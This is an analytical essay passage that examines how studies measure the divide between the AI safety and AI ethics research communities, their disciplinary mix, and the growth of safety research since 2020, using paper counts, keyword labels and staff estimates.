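These studies measure how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, which doesn't show how often computer scientists work with people from other disciplines. Safety and ethics are communities with shared interests, and each contains people from several disciplines. Suppose one computer scientist studies how systems exploit flaws in their reward signals, and another in the same department studies racial bias in face recognition. If they never write a paper together, that adds to the measured divide, although they have the same training. When a philosopher and an engineer write a paper on existential risk, their link is counted as safety with safety, so the results don't show that they work in different disciplines.

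Much of the ethics research probably comes from computing. Of the 6,442 papers Roytburg and Miller studied, 2,959 are pure ethics papers, and 1,461 came from three specialist conferences on ethics and safety. Even if all 1,461 were pure ethics papers, at least half of the pure ethics papers must have come from general conferences on AI, machine learning and language processing.

The main ethics conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT), also attracts many people with technical backgrounds. It supplied 814 of Roytburg and Miller's papers. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. Seventy-five per cent of respondents reported expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39 per cent in the humanities, social sciences or arts; some chose both. These figures are rough, because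 only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied and technical expertise can mean biology as well as computing. They suggest that the ethics side is more mixed than a machine-learning conference would be, but still has a technical majority.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the same distinction between fields and disciplines. They believe that safety and ethics draw on different disciplines in different proportions, and that this difference, rather than disagreement about values, may cause some of the tension between the two fields. But they list this as an open question, and neither their study nor Roytburg and Miller's recorded researchers' disciplines.

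The two studies are evidence of some separation between the safety and ethics communities. People who publish at these conferences tend to stay with either safety or ethics from one paper to the next, chains of co-authors between the two sides are somewhat longer than expected by chance, and few papers discuss the other side's arguments in detail. The size of the separation is less certain, because the labels inflate one measure and the other has no comparison group. Both studies also leave out the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on the foundations of alignment appears.

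Both also assume that there are two sides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that a simple division between ethics and safety does not accurately describe the debate about AI, and the large number of mixed authors fits their view. A study could test the assumption by having an algorithm find the groups from the links alone, as Laufer and colleagues did with citations between papers. The case for a divide would be much stronger if the algorithm found two large groups that matched the labels, but if it found many small ones, "safety" and "ethics" might just be names for loose collections of specialities.

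The same network could also show how much disciplines mix, if someone looked up the authors' degrees or departments. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so the list of authors is available. But the base rate would matter even more than it does for safety and ethics. If 90 per cent of the authors were computer scientists, random mixing would give a homophily of 82 per cent by discipline, so a result of 83 per cent would be almost no evidence of separation between disciplines.

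## How the mix has changed since 2020

Alignment research has grown so fast since 2020 that a discipline could publish far more of it every year and still end up with a smaller share. Suppose a study finds 100 alignment papers in its first year, 60 from machine learning and 40 from other fields. In its last year it finds 1,000, of which 200 are from other fields. Those fields now publish five times as many papers, but alignment research has become narrower because their share has halved from 40 to 20 per cent.

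Machine learning's rise from 60 to 80 per cent may also partly reflect a change in which papers are called alignment research. For example, suppose 300 of its 800 papers in the final year were about robustness, and researchers had published 100 similar papers in the first year that the study didn't count because nobody called that work alignment then. Excluding robustness papers from both years would make the rise smaller, from 60 to 71 per cent. Including them in both years would put machine learning's share at 80 per cent throughout.

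Some of the authors may also have trained in other fields. Suppose physicists and psychologists who had moved into machine learning wrote 100 of the other 500 machine-learning papers, while everyone in the first year had trained in the field their paper was counted under. If the papers were sorted by their authors' doctorates, machine learning's share would then be slightly smaller than in the first year.

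| How the study counts | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| By the labels people used at the time | 60 of 100 (60%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Without robustness papers in either year | 60 of 100 (60%) | 500 of 700 (71%) |
| With robustness papers in both years | 160 of 200 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| By doctorate, without robustness papers | 60 of 100 (60%) | 400 of 700 (57%) |

The example combines growth in every field, a larger share for one field, the relabelling of existing work, and migration from other subjects. Yearly totals are enough to show growth, but showing a change in shares requires recording a discipline for every paper. Detecting relabelling requires applying the same rule to every year, and detecting migration requires finding out what the authors did before.

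### Growth in the number of papers

Research on AI safety was growing well before 2020. Juric and colleagues, whose counts end in 2019, found strong growth in work on ethics and adversarial robustness, and in the smaller topics of value alignment and safe exploration. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found increasing growth from 2016 in the peer-reviewed papers they collected, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning.

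ETO reports that the number of safety research articles published per year grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, to a little over four times the 2017 number. Roughly 30,000 articles appeared in this period. If the yearly number grew at a steady rate, it rose by 33 per cent a year, from about 2,200 to about 9,100. The 315 per cent figure measures only total growth, so it would be the same whether every discipline had quadrupled its output or machine learning had supplied all of the increase.

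Subtracting ETO's later totals from one another can't reliably extend the yearly series, because ETO has updated its data over time and the totals are rounded. The results are implausible. The total for 2018 to 2023 is about 15,000 articles higher than the total for 2017 to 2022. Since the later period drops 2017 and adds 2023, this would put 2023 at about 17,000 articles, nearly twice as many as 2022. The total for 2019 to 2024 is only about 11,000 higher than the total for 2018 to 2023, which would put 2024 at about 14,000, well below 2023.

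Roytburg and Miller chart the number of safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences for each year from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 data are incomplete because NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, had not yet added that year's papers to the official collections. The missing papers probably affect the safety count more than the ethics count, because ethics has its own specialist conferences. An apparent slowdown in safety research in 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of a real one.

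*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the two missing ones, which supplied 43 per cent of its papers from 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as mainly safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The model classified 34 of the 6,946 papers from 2020 as safety, compared with 1,282 of the 20,160 from 2025, a rise from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent.

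The conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers, and safety's share of them rose 13-fold, so the number of safety papers grew about 38-fold. Safety overtook ethics, but the number of ethics papers still at least doubled because their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

The 38-fold figure is uncertain because it starts from so few papers. If the model missed another 34 safety papers from 2020, the growth would be 19-fold. The general trend is more certain, since *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also found a rising share. But if lawyers and philosophers increased their output just as fast in their own journals, neither study would show it.

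Strauss and colleagues chart safety research by topic and year for the eleven companies and universities they studied. Work on alignment and on testing and evaluation accelerated, while the companies consistently published little on policy or on the effects of products in use. The chart ends in March 2025, so its 2025 totals can't be compared with those of full years.

Strauss and colleagues also found signs that several of the institutions published less generative-AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. If so, the published literature could shift towards universities, and perhaps towards the disciplines of university researchers, even if no one changed jobs.

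### When existing work becomes safety research

Many of Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords are established machine-learning topics, such as "distributional shift", "interpretability" and "formal verification", so someone who has spent ten years studying how image classifiers cope with unfamiliar photographs could count as a safety researcher. Other keywords, such as "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules), became common only after chatbots appeared. A fixed list of keywords can therefore match more papers each year partly because researchers have started using those words more often.

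A change of vocabulary can also move work from ethics to safety. A researcher trying to stop a language model from producing abuse might write about "hate speech", which is on the ethics list, or "guardrails", which is on the safety list. If researchers came to prefer "guardrails", safety would appear to grow at the expense of ethics.

Silva's definitions class work on robustness and explanation as reliability if the system is narrow or already in use, which keeps much older machine-learning work out of the safety total. But they count research on interpreting "highly capable systems" as safety. A researcher who studied small image classifiers in 2020 and studies large language models now could therefore be reclassified from reliability to safety because the systems improved, despite having the same training and using much the same methods. Comparing the yearly totals for the two classes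 would help to show how common this was.

None of these studies measures how much of the growth is relabelling. One way to find out would be to look up what people who published safety papers in 2025 were publishing in 2020. Someone who was already writing about robustness has probably gained a new label, while someone who was writing about protein folding has changed subject. People who published nothing in 2020 would need a separate group, because many of them will have been students.

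Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied changes in wording instead of the number of papers. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts on similar subjects usually score higher.

Safety and ethics papers became more similar on average over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way. This could mean that safety researchers had taken up social questions, or that social scientists had joined them.

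Similarity could also rise without anyone moving between disciplines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Researchers on both sides also write more about language models than they used to, so they share more vocabulary even when they disagree. The safety collection also changes over time. The search that supplied most of its first 383 papers ended in November 2023, so nearly all of the later papers come from selected laboratories and researchers.

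### Counting people instead of papers

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety point in a different direction from the conference papers. The best-known public estimates, from 2022 and 2025, use full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one person:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical staff | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |
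| Technical share | 75% | 55% |

On these figures, the technical workforce doubled while its share of the total fell by 20 percentage points. The 2025 estimate came from a list of organisations that its compiler found with web searches and an AI research tool. The compiler then visited each organisation's website and estimated its number of staff, which gave about 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones.

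The numbers for individual organisations are rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It lists 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number of technical staff at about 18. The non-technical list counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but one of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The lists also miss several Chinese groups and many university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

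Some of the fivefold growth in non-technical staff probably comes from listing more organisations. Organisations founded by the end of 2022 account for about 300 of the 489 people, three times the estimate for the whole non-technical field in that year. Either these organisations tripled in size within three years or the earlier estimate missed many of their staff. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's effects on society and which many people would class as AI ethics organisations. If the 2022 estimate excluded them, adding them later would be another case of relabelling.

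The 2025 estimate also includes a chart going back to 2010, which uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded. Anthropic's 40 technical safety staff, for example, all appear in the chart from 2021, the year the company was founded. This makes the earlier totals too high, so the chart's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff is probably too low.

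Even accurate headcounts wouldn't show a change in disciplines, because "non-technical" describes a kind of work, not a discipline. The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI, along with forecasters, a grant-maker and a service for whistleblowers. Their staff could have degrees in law, economics, philosophy or computer science. The technical list includes PIBBSS, the fellowship that recruited philosophers and biologists, so a philosopher there would count as technical.

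The number of people who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles also grew, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Governance research probably did grow, since governments set up several new AI bodies in those years. But scholars choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase may come from people who already did related work, such as lawyers who have long written about technology, adding a new label.

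### Research on how people respond to AI

One sign of a broader mix of disciplines would be more research on people, such as experiments on whether chatbots can change their opinions, mislead them with flattery or make them emotionally dependent. Strauss and colleagues' data provide a baseline. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to persuasion, sycophancy, addictive features and reward hacking. After splitting the credit for shared papers, they found 16 papers from universities and six from companies, together about 0.4 per cent of the generative-AI research in their collection. None dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with AI systems.

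The 22 papers are only a rough count of research on people. Researchers can study reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its performance is scored, without human participants. But a paper about "companionship" or "emotional reliance" would not match any of the search terms. Only 38 per cent of the papers counted as safety research, so a yearly count of safety papers would have missed most of them.

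The baseline ends in March 2025, so it would not include any later surge. Later studies may also be split across categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance under ethics, although a psychologist might study both in the same experiment. Counting only safety papers could therefore miss part of any growth in interest in human behaviour.

There is little sign in Silva's figures, which run to the end of 2025, that research on people has transformed the field. Ninety-four per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and safety researchers used evidence from participants, audits and systems in use much less than ethics researchers did. More than half of the safety papers are from 2025, so these figures mainly describe recent work. Even if all the other safety papers, those that didn't rely on automated metrics, came from 2025, they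 would make up only about a tenth of that year's safety papers. However, some of the 94 per cent could also have used human participants, and psychologists may publish their experiments in journals that the study didn't cover.

Research on people could also grow quickly without changing the mix much. If two of the 34 safety papers in 2020 and 100 of the 1,282 in 2025 had reported experiments on people, the number of such papers would have grown fiftyfold, but their share would have risen only from 6 to 8 per cent. That growth would not show whether psychologists had joined the field, because computer scientists can run experiments on people too.

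### No series of disciplinary shares

None of these series tracks each discipline's share of alignment research over time. The closest comparison is Wahle and colleagues' record of which fields natural language processing researchers cited, but it covers a different field and ends in 2022. The conference data show that safety makes up a larger share of machine-learning research than it did in 2020, but not whether more of safety research now comes from machine learning.

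A study could give a first answer by comparing the doctorates of people who wrote safety papers in 2020 and 2025, using the same rule to choose papers for both years. If about 80 per cent had computing degrees, random samples of 200 authors from each year could reliably detect a change of about 12 percentage points, but would often miss a smaller one. Separate results for alignment would need a larger sample. If the study included arXiv papers, it would also have to allow for arXiv's rule change of October 2025.

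Each author's earlier publications would also show how many had moved from other subjects. A physicist who switched to machine learning before 2020 should not count as a new arrival in 2025, even though she would count as a physicist in both years.
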